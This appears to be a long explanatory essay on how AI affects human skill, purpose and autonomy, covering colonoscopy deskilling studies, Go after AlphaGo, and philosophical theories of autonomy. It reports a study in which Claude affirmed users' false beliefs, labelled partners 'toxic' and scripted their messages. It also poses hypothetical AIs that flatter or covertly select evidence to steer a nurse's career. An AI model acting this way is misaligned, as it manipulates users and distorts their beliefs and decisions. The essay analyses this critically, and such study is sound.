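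Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 184 of those 648 patients, 39 more than they did.

The study compared detection rates over time, without a control group of doctors who never used AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients differed and that the study didn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera. If doctors rushed their inspections that winter, that alone could have lowered the detection rate. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The drop remained after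 the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not fall. Margondai and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But the doctors found only about 90 advanced adenomas across the two periods, so the study could easily have missed a modest decline.

Plausibly, the doctors had got used to waiting for the AI to point things out. Zhou cites an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the AI was on. If that habit carried over to days without AI, doctors would miss more at the edges of the picture.

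A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
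|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change in either group between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the estimate is precise enough to make a lasting drop as large as the Polish one unlikely. The result for the less experienced doctors is much less certain because some of them did very few examinations in the last phase, one only 14.

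Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off once the AI is gone. If so, there is less reason to worry about a hospital that gives up its AI than about one that uses it most days and has an occasional breakdown. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose much skill.

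*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one, even though the worry is common.

### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

A small study of brain activity has had far more publicity. In the 2025 preprint *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues asked 54 people to write essays with a language model, with a search engine or with no help, and recorded their brains' electrical activity with sensors on the scalp (EEG). Margondai and colleagues report that the more help people had, the less connected activity there was between different parts of their brains. In the first session, 83% of the language-model group couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just written.

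We would expect lower brain activity during an easier task, whatever the long-term effects. Someone who takes the lift uses their leg muscles less than someone on the stairs, but the lift hasn't injured their legs. So this finding is not evidence that ChatGPT harms the brain, though some accounts of the study treat it that way. The trouble with quoting is also unsurprising, since people remember sentences better when they have composed them.

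In 2026, Kohrs and colleagues published a comment documenting problems with the study's data analysis and reporting. Margondai and colleagues therefore treat the findings as "suggestive at most", which seems right. The study gives some reason to think that people engage less with an essay when a machine writes much of it. To show lasting harm, researchers would have to follow people for much longer and test them on tasks they did without AI.

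### What people gain by offloading

People have worried about handing mental work to tools since Plato, who thought writing would weaken memory. Writing probably did change what people memorised, but hardly anyone thinks literacy made people less intelligent. Margondai and colleagues cite two syntheses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. A third synthesis, covering more than 400,000 older adults, found less cognitive impairment among those who used technology. This is weaker evidence than the sample size suggests, because cognitive decline may cause people to stop using technology.

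The calculator studies are better evidence because they show that handing over one part of a task can leave more time to practise another. A student who doesn't have to do long division can spend the lesson on what division is for. But a chatbot can also explain that, choose the method and write up the answer, which may leave the student with nothing to practise.

Working people often use the time AI saves them to do something harder. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reports a survey of 331 developers at Microsoft. Asked what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, 45% described doing familiar work faster and 36.9% described work they previously couldn't do. These are self-reports and could be mistaken, since the Turkish students were also sure that they had learned. Still, a developer who ships a working program in a language she never studied has gained something,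 even if she couldn't pass a test on that language.

Testing people without a tool they will always have may also seem unfair. If a chatbot can be part of someone's mind, as the extended-mind thesis allows, removing it before an exam is like asking Otto for the museum's address without his notebook. This objection is good when all that matters is getting the job done, but much weaker when the person is supposed to check the tool, because she then needs some ability that doesn't come from it.

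Design can prevent much of the harm. In Turkey, the tutor version removed nearly all of the exam loss, though we can't tell whether the hints or the correct solutions made the difference, because the researchers added both at once. Microsoft's review *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) likewise says the danger to critical thinking comes from general-purpose chatbots without such safeguards. AI can also teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which those who had ChatGPT's hints in mathematics improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help.

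*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* describes a mentoring scheme for disadvantaged students in which the AI was allowed to discuss strategy but not to supply answers. The scheme helped them manage their own learning. However, a student who wants the answer can get around any such design by opening another chatbot. The students in Turkey couldn't, because a teacher and another member of staff were watching.

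### Signs of distorted judgement

People can lose a skill without becoming less able to run their own lives. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They looked for a more serious problem, which they call **situational disempowerment**. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't fit those values.

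They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, which would distort her beliefs. It might press her into putting economic needs first when that isn't what she cares about, which would distort her value judgement. Or she might be short of time and let it write a public comment that fails to express her view, which would distort her action but leave her beliefs and values intact.

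The researchers used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from eight days in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". The ratings mainly cover the *potential* for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values. The researchers compare this to a patient's position with a doctor, who controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor could mislead the patient, but most doctors don't.

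Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, severe potential for distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In typical cases, Claude told users that they really were under surveillance, or that they were prophets. It agreed with what users already believed more often than it invented falsehoods. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. In some of these, Claude called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote every message in a courtship, specifying the emojis and how many hours to wait before replying.

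Rates were much higher when the subject was personal. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software. Severe cases were rare, but at a rate of 0.076%, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them daily.

Some transcripts contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that seemed contrary to their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, writing "It wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

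The researchers found no confirmed case of a distorted value judgement. They warn against taking comfort from that, because they could confirm a case only if the user noticed the distortion and told Claude in the same conversation. Someone who has absorbed an AI's idea of a good husband would probably think it was her own.

This is the largest study of its kind, but it can't show how many people AI harmed, because the researchers saw only single conversations and didn't follow anyone afterwards. A woman who asks Claude whether her boyfriend is manipulating her may get a confident yes and then ignore it. The study also doesn't compare AI with friends and advice columnists, who also give confident verdicts on people they have never met.

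Rating errors could also matter a lot because severe cases are so rare. The larger model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale that would include rating a moderate case as severe. If the model wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the rate for distorted beliefs. Sharma and colleagues say that their figures are not precise estimates.

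Anthropic was also studying its own product, with its own models as judges, and it has an interest in low numbers. Two of the four authors work there, and outsiders can't read the conversations to check the ratings. But the company published several unflattering findings, along with the instructions it gave the models, so that rivals could run the same search on their own chatbots.

The problem seemed to be growing. Sharma and colleagues rated more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The rise came around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was too gradual for the new models to explain fully. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or the models may have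 made fewer obvious mistakes for users to give feedback on, so personal conversations made up more of the sample.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions also got a larger share of thumbs up than average. So did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their values, partly because the researchers used regret as one of the signs that this had happened.

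Training on people's preferences can make a chatbot flatter its users, and could also teach it to make their judgements for them. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 invented conversations designed to prompt Claude to do this. Choosing the highest-scored replies made little difference to how often it happened, even though the preference model was trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. One possible reason is that people gave their preferences soon after reading a reply, and someone who is glad at first to be told to leave her husband may feel differently a year later.

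## Do people keep their purpose and creativity where machines are far better?

In Iain Banks's science-fiction novels about a civilisation called the Culture, humans live beside vast, superior AIs called Minds, which run the ships and cities. The humans are healthy and free, have all the material goods they need, and usually choose to die after about four hundred years. In *Consider Phlebas*, Banks writes that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy by itself is "the urge not to feel useless", so it sends people out to help less advanced civilisations.

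Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argues in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) that the lives of the humans in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels lack something important. Anyone who wants something asks a Mind, one of the Culture's superintelligent machines, how to get it, and the Mind obliges, so nobody lives by their own strength. They play complicated games, but the results have no lasting effect on their lives. Even their good works are a weak justification for their lives, because a Mind could do them better and faster.

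Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's Narnia books. Four children fight the White Witch, but Aslan defeats her and could have led the army without them. The Culture's Minds likewise manage well without humans, but "the humans need to be needed". He concludes that people with human emotions shouldn't share a playing field with superintelligences. Either the superintelligences should stay off it, or the people on it should be a new kind who don't mind being outclassed.

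He isn't against Minds as such. He wants humans to become Minds themselves, growing in intelligence at whatever pace makes for a good life. In the meantime, he would prefer the first superintelligence not to be conscious, so that it wouldn't replace humans as the main characters in the story.

Making machines without consciousness wouldn't make people any more useful, though. An unconscious machine that cures a disease leaves a medical researcher with as little to do as a conscious one would. She would keep her purpose only if the machine left the work to her, but her patients would want the machine to cure them.

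### What readers replied

Several readers of Yudkowsky's post doubted that growing into Minds would solve the problem. If six billion people chose their own pace, somebody would go as fast as possible, and everyone else would live beside a superior mind that used to be human. Yudkowsky answered that an overseer could fence off the fastest growers or slow the rate at which they experience time. That would work only if people accepted such an overseer, which would have great power over how they lived.

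Another reader thought he had confused what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means. When a tap breaks, most of us call a plumber and feel no loss of self-reliance. But people who call a plumber usually have other work that somebody needs them to do, and in the Culture a Mind could do that work too.

One reader saw no reason to mind machines being far better, because he had never expected to be the main character. Nearly everyone already lives alongside people who are much better at what they do. A village doctor knows there are better doctors in the city, but her patients still need her because those doctors are busy, and machine minds might not be scarce in the same way.

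A defender of the Culture argued that the Minds would still have an economic reason to keep humans around, because a country that is worse at making everything can still gain from trade. Someone else replied with an example in which a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, and a human can make one widget or one gadget. If the human makes a widget and the Mind divides its time equally, together they make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Two Minds could make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, so if the materials that support the human could run a second Mind instead, keeping the human would nearly halve output. The usual case for trade assumes that both partners will exist anyway, so it doesn't guarantee that anyone will need humans.

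In Banks's *Look to Windward*, as one reader recalled, a famous composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as beautiful as his. It could, but it tells him that this takes nothing away from his achievement, and they go on to discuss people who climb mountains when they could go up by helicopter. Another reader pointed out that people still hold chess tournaments. Both replies are good when people value the activity itself, but not when they mainly need the result, as in a mountain rescue, where the rescuer should take the helicopter.

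### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do in a "solved world", where technology can achieve any practical aim better than human effort can. Losing paid work is the easier problem, since people could take up hobbies, but many hobbies would also lose their practical purpose. People would have no need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a machine could put the knowledge straight into their heads.

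Bostrom thinks people's lives could still be very good when machines are far better than they are, with pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people value for their own sake. People could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they decide to get a ball into a hole using only a club. Some purposes would survive because they depend on ties between particular people. If a woman wants her father to write a song for her wedding, a machine can't fulfill that wish by writing a better one.

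The golf example doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky's earlier complaint that games lack consequences. The father's song for his daughter is a better answer because it matters to her and only he can supply it. But this purpose depends on her continuing to want his song. The trial by Ibrahim and colleagues of AI that flatters its users hints that we might come to prefer machines for company as well as for work. If we did, fewer people would have this kind of purpose.

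### Go since AlphaGo

Go gives us ten years of evidence about people whose life's work a machine does better. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one. Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that AlphaGo's engineers put the chance of a human playing its most famous move at 1 in 10,000.

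Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They used KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human, to score each one:

quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's choice − win rate after the player's choice)

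A player's move scores 97 if it gives a 52% chance of winning when KataGo's move would give 55%. Scores changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016. The average gain was about 0.6 points for familiar moves and 1.1 for novel ones, which are the first in a game to depart from every earlier game on record. Novel moves scored an average of 0.61 points lower than other moves before superhuman AI, but only 0.09 lower afterwards. Players also began to play novel moves earlier in the game.

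Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players were simply memorising the programs' moves. When they left out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest had still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games are unique by move 21. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's recommendations, which a memorised sequence wouldn't cover. To avoid crediting players with a program's inventions, the researchers added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the historical record, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

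These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely. There was no comparison group of professionals without access to AI, but it would be a strange coincidence if something else had ended 66 flat years just then. A more serious problem is that KataGo, the program used to rate the play, is also one that many players learn from. Some of the rise could come from players adopting its style. Since that style wins games, though, most of the rise is probably real improvement.

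Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how entangled games are, meaning how much the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another. In a more entangled game, a single move can affect several fights at once. Since AlphaGo, professionals have kept their games more entangled, closer to how programs play. A general rise in skill wouldn't explain this, because better players normally have less entangled games than beginners. But the increase began around 2008, when much weaker programs were appearing, so AlphaGo can't have started it.

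### More new moves, but more alike?

Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, distinguish novelty (how far a work departs from earlier ones) from diversity (how much a group's works differ from each other). If a game-playing program finds a new opening and every professional adopts it, novelty goes up and diversity may go down.

There are signs of this in Go. *PGD* (2022), a paper on a large database of professional games, found that players' agreement with AI rose steeply after 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that many players and fans find the new openings repetitive, and that the world's top player, Shin Jinseo, matches AI's choices over 37% of the time. That figure alone is poor evidence of copying, because a study by Shin and colleagues found 40% across seven decades of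 professional openings, though the two may count different moves.

It is also unclear whether AI made openings more uniform. Youngblood and colleagues cite a study by Bret Beheim of four centuries of games, which found that the diversity of openings peaked in the early 1980s and was already falling before AlphaGo, as a few large groups of players replaced many small ones. Compared with that decline, superhuman AI caused only a modest and brief disturbance.

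The evidence from online chess is more directly about AI. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) reports that the more AI feedback players received, the less varied their openings were as a group (a correlation of −0.59). This doesn't settle the cause, because keen players may both seek more feedback and prefer standard openings. The researchers therefore also compared the variety of openings just before and after the website changed its feedback feature, using unrelated changes to the site as a control.

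### Why Lee Sedol stopped

Lee retired in 2019. The explanation most people remember, reported by CNN (2019), is that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". He also had other reasons. Futurism reports that he had already left the Korean professional league over how it handled money, and that his nationality kept him out of the leagues in China and Japan.

In later interviews, he describes a different loss. "I could no longer enjoy the game," he says in Wakabayashi and Young's *Defeated by artificial intelligence, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024). In Yeon's *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo* (2026), he told the Korean newspaper *Financial News* that he had learned Go as an art, which should have no correct answers, and that players now study from what amounts to an answer sheet. He had hoped to advance the game and inspire others by showing them the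 way, but he could no longer do that once he had to follow AI, and being a professional lost its meaning for him.

Wanting to be unbeatable is different from wanting to lead other players to new ideas. Most professionals never had a realistic hope of being unbeatable. Lee's older brother, also a professional, still competes and trains with AI. Yudkowsky's worry was much closer to the second ambition, because a player who achieves it contributes something that lasts beyond the game.

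Lee said in September 2026 that Go had shown how quickly our abilities rise when we study AI, according to Jang's *The More You Use AI, the More New 'Human Moves' Appear* (2026). But Seoul Shinmun's *Lee Sedol on the Tenth Anniversary of the AlphaGo Match* (2026) reports that he also thinks AI has widened the gap between players, because the best ones are better at using it. So a whole profession can become more skilled and original while one of its most creative members loses his reason to take part.

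Other players reject the idea of an answer sheet. The Go teacher Nate Morse, in an interview with the game designer Frank Lantz, calls it the most toxic way to view the game, which he sees as an exploration by two people. He says weaker players have become far too confident that a move is right because KataGo agrees. He prefers to form a theory, test it on KataGo and work out why he was wrong. He thinks AI used this way teaches top professionals "ways to be more creative". Morse took up Go after Lee's defeat, so he never learned the game as Lee did and then saw it change.

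Morse and Lantz were discussing a match from July 2026, in which Shin Jinseo played KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. The organisers had also switched off some of the features that help KataGo in handicap games. Shin lost the first game and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points. In the second game he chose a long and difficult opening sequence that he had learned with KataGo's help. The match was exciting even though nobody doubted which player was stronger, because the handicap gave Shin a hard but possible goal. This was an artificial purpose of the kind Bostrom describes, and it seems to have worked very well.

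### Chess and hidden ideas

In chess, where machines have been ahead since the 1990s, researchers have tried to draw lessons for human players from a stronger program. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, for patterns of activity that guided its choice of moves. They kept the patterns that were unusual in human games and that another AI could learn from examples, since a person probably couldn't learn an idea that another AI couldn't.

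Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four did better on the new positions. With so few people, practice could account for some of the improvement, and solving puzzles is easier than using an idea in a tournament. Still, the experiment suggests that people can learn some of a superior mind's discoveries, at least when somebody selects the teachable ones. But the grandmasters were learning ideas that AlphaZero had found, whereas Lee missed making discoveries himself.

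Chess is thriving. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and in December 2022 Chess.com announced that it had passed 100 million members. Many of those accounts are surely idle, and the pandemic and a television drama brought in a lot of players. Still, the game's popularity 25 years after Kasparov's defeat suggests that people can enjoy chess even when machines play it better.

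### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics is a harder test because people outside the field use the results, and a new one because AI has only recently begun to solve major open problems. On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao and the other signatories accept that AI can solve such problems, but they object to companies using famous ones as a benchmark. They argue that solving these problems was only ever a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

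If they are right, mathematicians have a purpose that machines can't take from them, because people must still understand a proof for themselves even when a machine has found it. A machine might explain the proof better than any human teacher, and then people would understand more mathematics than ever.

But a purpose is easier to keep than a job. Universities have employed mathematicians partly because nobody else could produce their results, and may be less willing to pay people to understand results that already exist. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

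Anxious people may have been more likely to answer, and some who expect to leave may stay. We also can't tell from the answers how many had lost their sense of purpose, since someone can love mathematics and still expect to leave because there will be fewer posts. But almost all the respondents replied before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the mood may have worsened since. The medallists are also in a more comfortable position than the people surveyed, because they have already made their discoveries. A student who hoped to be the first to prove something may instead find herself following a machine, as Lee did.

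### Why games may be a poor guide

Go and chess tournaments can ban computer help, and nobody is worse off when the players make weaker moves than a program like KataGo would. The bans need some policing, because cheating with AI is very common in online Go, according to Morse. A hospital couldn't reserve difficult diagnoses for human doctors to protect their sense of purpose, because patients would die as a result.

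Every game of chess is also a new contest, so two schoolchildren can have a thrilling match regardless of what games computers have already played. But a theorem needs to be proved only once. If an AI has already proved a conjecture, a mathematician can look for a more illuminating proof, but she can't be the first to settle it.

As Dean points out, Go has fixed rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. This makes it easy to tell that players have improved. A career or a marriage has no such score, and people disagree about what makes a good one. A Go program also advises its users only on how to win, without suggesting that they might be happier doing something else. An AI that people consult about everything could influence which purposes they choose.

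In some ways games make the future look too bleak, because being outclassed matters more in a contest than in most of life. Much of what people do for their friends and children is valuable because of who does it, so they don't need to be the best at it.

But Lee's later life shows that losing one field to a machine is much easier to bear than losing all of them. Since retiring he has written books, lectured, designed board games and taught at a university, and he told Yeon that he is still looking for his main pursuit. He could try all of these because AlphaGo could only play Go. A mind superior at everything would also be better than him at whatever he tried next.

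## When does being shaped by a wiser mind take away autonomy?

People get the beliefs and values that autonomy requires from parents, teachers and friends, along with the language for thinking about them. Anyone who fears that a superior machine mind would shape people's values therefore has to explain why its influence would be worse than the influences of an ordinary childhood. Jennifer Nedelsky, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, argues that what makes people autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships". For example, a teacher who shows a girl how to find flaws in an argument gives her more control over her beliefs.

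So influence alone can't destroy autonomy, but some upbringings do go badly wrong. The philosopher Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant, who grows up sharing all his father's values. His childhood must differ from a good one in something other than how much it influenced him.

### Three nurses

Suppose three nurses, Nora, Colin and Gwen, hope to retrain as doctors. Each talks with an AI most evenings, and after a year all three have dropped the idea and are happy to stay in nursing.

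Nora's AI argued openly against the plan. It told her how long the training would take, what it would cost and how few applicants her age got places. She checked the figures, discussed them with two doctors and found one mistake, which didn't change the conclusion.

Colin's AI hardly argued. It responded with delight when he described a good shift, telling him how lucky his patients were. It was only polite when he mentioned medical school, and by spring he had stopped mentioning it.

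Gwen asked her AI for accounts by nurses who had become doctors. Everything it showed her was true, but it picked accounts of debt, exhaustion and regret and didn't tell her it had left out those by people who loved their new work. She read what it gave her carefully and drew a sensible conclusion from it.

Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires, and the nurses do better by some standards than others:

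| Possible requirement | Nora | Colin | Gwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsing the new preference | Met | Met | Met |
| Reflecting independently | Met | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Not resisting the influence, even after seeing how it worked | Met | Unclear | Not met |
| Being ready to answer to critics | Met | Probably not met | Met |
| Having real power over one's own life | Unclear | Unclear | Probably not met |
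| Freedom from hidden influence | Met | Partly met | Not met |

### Why endorsement is not enough

Frankfurt's test, as with his delighted addict, is whether people endorse the desires that move them. He later described this endorsement as a kind of satisfaction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explains as an absence of "restlessness or resistance". All three nurses are satisfied with their desires in this sense.

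So would the victim of a hypnotist who implanted both a desire and the victim's approval of it. Frankfurt accepted this, because he thought that if people identify with what moves them, it doesn't matter how they came to do so. He had a reason to think this, since nobody chooses their first values. But his test can't detect what a persuasive AI has done. Suppose 95% of people who work out their own values are content with them, and an AI leaves 95% of its users just as content with whatever it led them to want. We then can't tell from Colin's contentment which group he is in. Wittgenstein imagined a man who bought several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it said was true. Asking Colin whether he approves of his preference is a similar mistake if the AI produced both the preference and the approval.

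We can't dismiss an endorsement just because someone's influence produced it, though. Nora approves of her decision because she respects evidence, and she learned to respect evidence from her teachers. So we need to know how the influence worked.

### How the desire arose

In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Gerald Dworkin added a condition for autonomy called procedural independence, which requires that other people's influence not subvert someone's ability to reflect on what they want. Education can strengthen that ability, whereas hypnosis and subliminal messages bypass it.

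Nora clearly meets this condition. Colin was free to think about medicine, but the AI made the subject less rewarding, so he thought about it less. Gwen reflected more carefully than Colin, but on a rigged sample. If Dworkin's condition protects only the ability to reason, Gwen meets it. But it should also protect the material she reasons with. Otherwise, a jury that heard only the prosecution would count as having reached an independent verdict.

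John Christman looks at the history of the desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions from 1991, which are roughly these:

1. The person did not resist the development of the desire while attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it.
2. Their lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Their reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

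We could apply this by showing each nurse a full record of the year. Nora would learn nothing new. Gwen would find the missing accounts and probably be furious. Colin might be embarrassed, or he might say that he had badly needed someone to appreciate his work. In a later version, Christman asks whether people would feel alienated from the desire itself after reflecting on its history. This test is easier to satisfy, because Gwen could be angry with the AI and still be glad she is a nurse.

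Paul Benson's counterexample is an eighteen-year-old student who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance because she has absorbed the fashion industry's idea that her worth depends on it. She holds the idea so deeply that she might not have resisted it even if she had watched herself absorb it. Similarly, after ten more years Gwen might think it perfectly sensible for an AI to decide what she reads, and be untroubled by the record. Christman's second condition should rule this out, but the AI could have shaped her without inhibiting her reflection, by encouraging her to reflect every evening, always in the direction it favoured.

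If we judged Gwen's case by what she would have thought before the year began, we would also have to condemn good teachers. A fourteen-year-old boy who hates poetry would resist his English teacher's plan to make him love it, but at thirty he may be very grateful to her.

*Autonomy, History, and the Origins of Our Desires* argues that a desire is autonomous, whatever its origin, if the person has since engaged with it in the right way. Gwen could make her preference her own by meeting some happy doctors, thinking again and still choosing nursing. The idea is attractive because it lets people recover from a bad influence. But Gwen needs information from somewhere else, because the same AI will show her the same accounts.

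### The terms of the relationship

Relational theories put more weight on a person's dealings with others. Andrea Westlund holds that autonomous people are ready to answer for their commitments when someone challenges them. She contrasts them with the Deferential Wife, an example from the philosopher Thomas Hill. The wife buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and hardly forms any interests of her own. She may endorse this wholeheartedly, but if a friend questions it, she can offer only her husband's reasons.

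If Colin's sister asked why he gave up on medicine, and he could say only that it feels right and that the AI thinks he is a wonderful nurse, he would do badly on Westlund's test. Gwen would do well, because she could explain her decision at length and would reconsider it if someone introduced her to a happy doctor.

Gwen therefore passes Westlund's test but fails Christman's original one. Both results make sense if we distinguish a single decision from a person's general ability to run her life. Gwen's AI spoiled one decision but left her able to make others. Colin may be losing the habit of giving himself reasons, which could harm him more over a lifetime with an AI.

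Benson describes another way to lose that ability. A doctor treats his excitable wife as if she were mentally unstable, and because she trusts both him and medical science, she comes to doubt herself. She can reason as well as before but no longer feels competent to rely on her reasoning. A superior AI might have the same effect on a person, without any unkindness, by being right every time they disagreed.

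Marina Oshana thinks autonomy also depends on circumstances outside the mind. A person must have real power over the important parts of her life, so a feudal serf isn't autonomous however contented he is. By this standard, even Nora's autonomy may be in doubt if the company could switch her AI from open argument to silent selection without telling her, because she would be relying on the company not to do it.

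Khader (2020) objects in *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* that theories of this kind fail to limit paternalism when social conditions are bad and can recommend actions that reinforce oppression. If Nora isn't autonomous because of who controls her AI, other people have an excuse to overrule a decision she made with great care.

In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) argue that something similar happens to people who are close to an AI. OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026 affected an estimated 800,000 users, and many protested. Bye and Kuhlmann object that critics treated the protests as symptoms of dependency instead of listening to what users said they had lost. They think this presumption of incompetence most affects neurodivergent people and others whose ways of relating already attract suspicion. They are right to ask for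 respect, but a user can know exactly what she has lost without knowing how the AI influenced her.

The law might do better with a minimal standard like Uma Narayan's, which counts a normal adult's choice as autonomous unless the person is seriously impaired or outright coerced. Under that standard, nobody could overrule any of the nurses, but regulators could still forbid what Gwen's AI did.

### Was it manipulation?

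In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentional, hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. Influence is hidden when its target doesn't notice it and couldn't easily discover it. Persuasion and coercion are open. Someone robbed at gunpoint, for example, knows why he is handing over his wallet.

Gwen's AI fits this definition if it chose the accounts deliberately, because it relied on her taking a biased sample for a fair one. Colin's case is mixed, because he could see that his AI was warm, but perhaps not that it was warmer about nursing than about medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure also seem manipulative, although their targets usually notice them. Some philosophers therefore define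 manipulation as pressure short of coercion. Others define it as trickery that produces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention. If Colin is an ordinary nurse, the AI may have tricked him into an inflated view of his work. If he is superb, the praise was accurate, but the AI still gave it selectively to steer him.

A defender of Gwen's AI might say that the cheerful accounts came from a few lucky doctors and would have misled her. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) discusses cases like this, in which someone argues for a view they sincerely think is justified but leaves out true information for fear it will mislead. A father does this when he doesn't tell his teenage son about the uncle who smoked until he was ninety-five. But Gwen is an adult, and the AI could have shown her the accounts and explained how unusual they were.

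It is also possible that nobody meant to steer Gwen. A company might train an AI to keep people talking, and the AI might learn that nurses who stay in nursing have more free evenings to talk than medical students do. Some philosophers think manipulation requires intent. Michael Klenk instead counts an influence as manipulative if the influencer doesn't care whether its method reveals good reasons to the target. The dispute matters for deciding whom to blame but much less for Gwen's autonomy, because the missing accounts distort her choice either way.

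Sarah Buss doubts that manipulation has much to do with autonomy, because it leaves people to make their own choices. She also thinks some of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. Gwen made her own choice, but she was trying to choose the life that would suit her best, and the selection made her worse at that. Courtship is different partly because each person usually knows the other is trying to impress.

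### If the advice was good

Suppose Gwen would have hated being a doctor, and the AI knew it. Susser and colleagues think hidden influence would still harm her, because it interferes with how she decides, whatever the result. They imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit vanishes for no apparent reason. He would be pleased, but also confused and suspicious about what had changed him.

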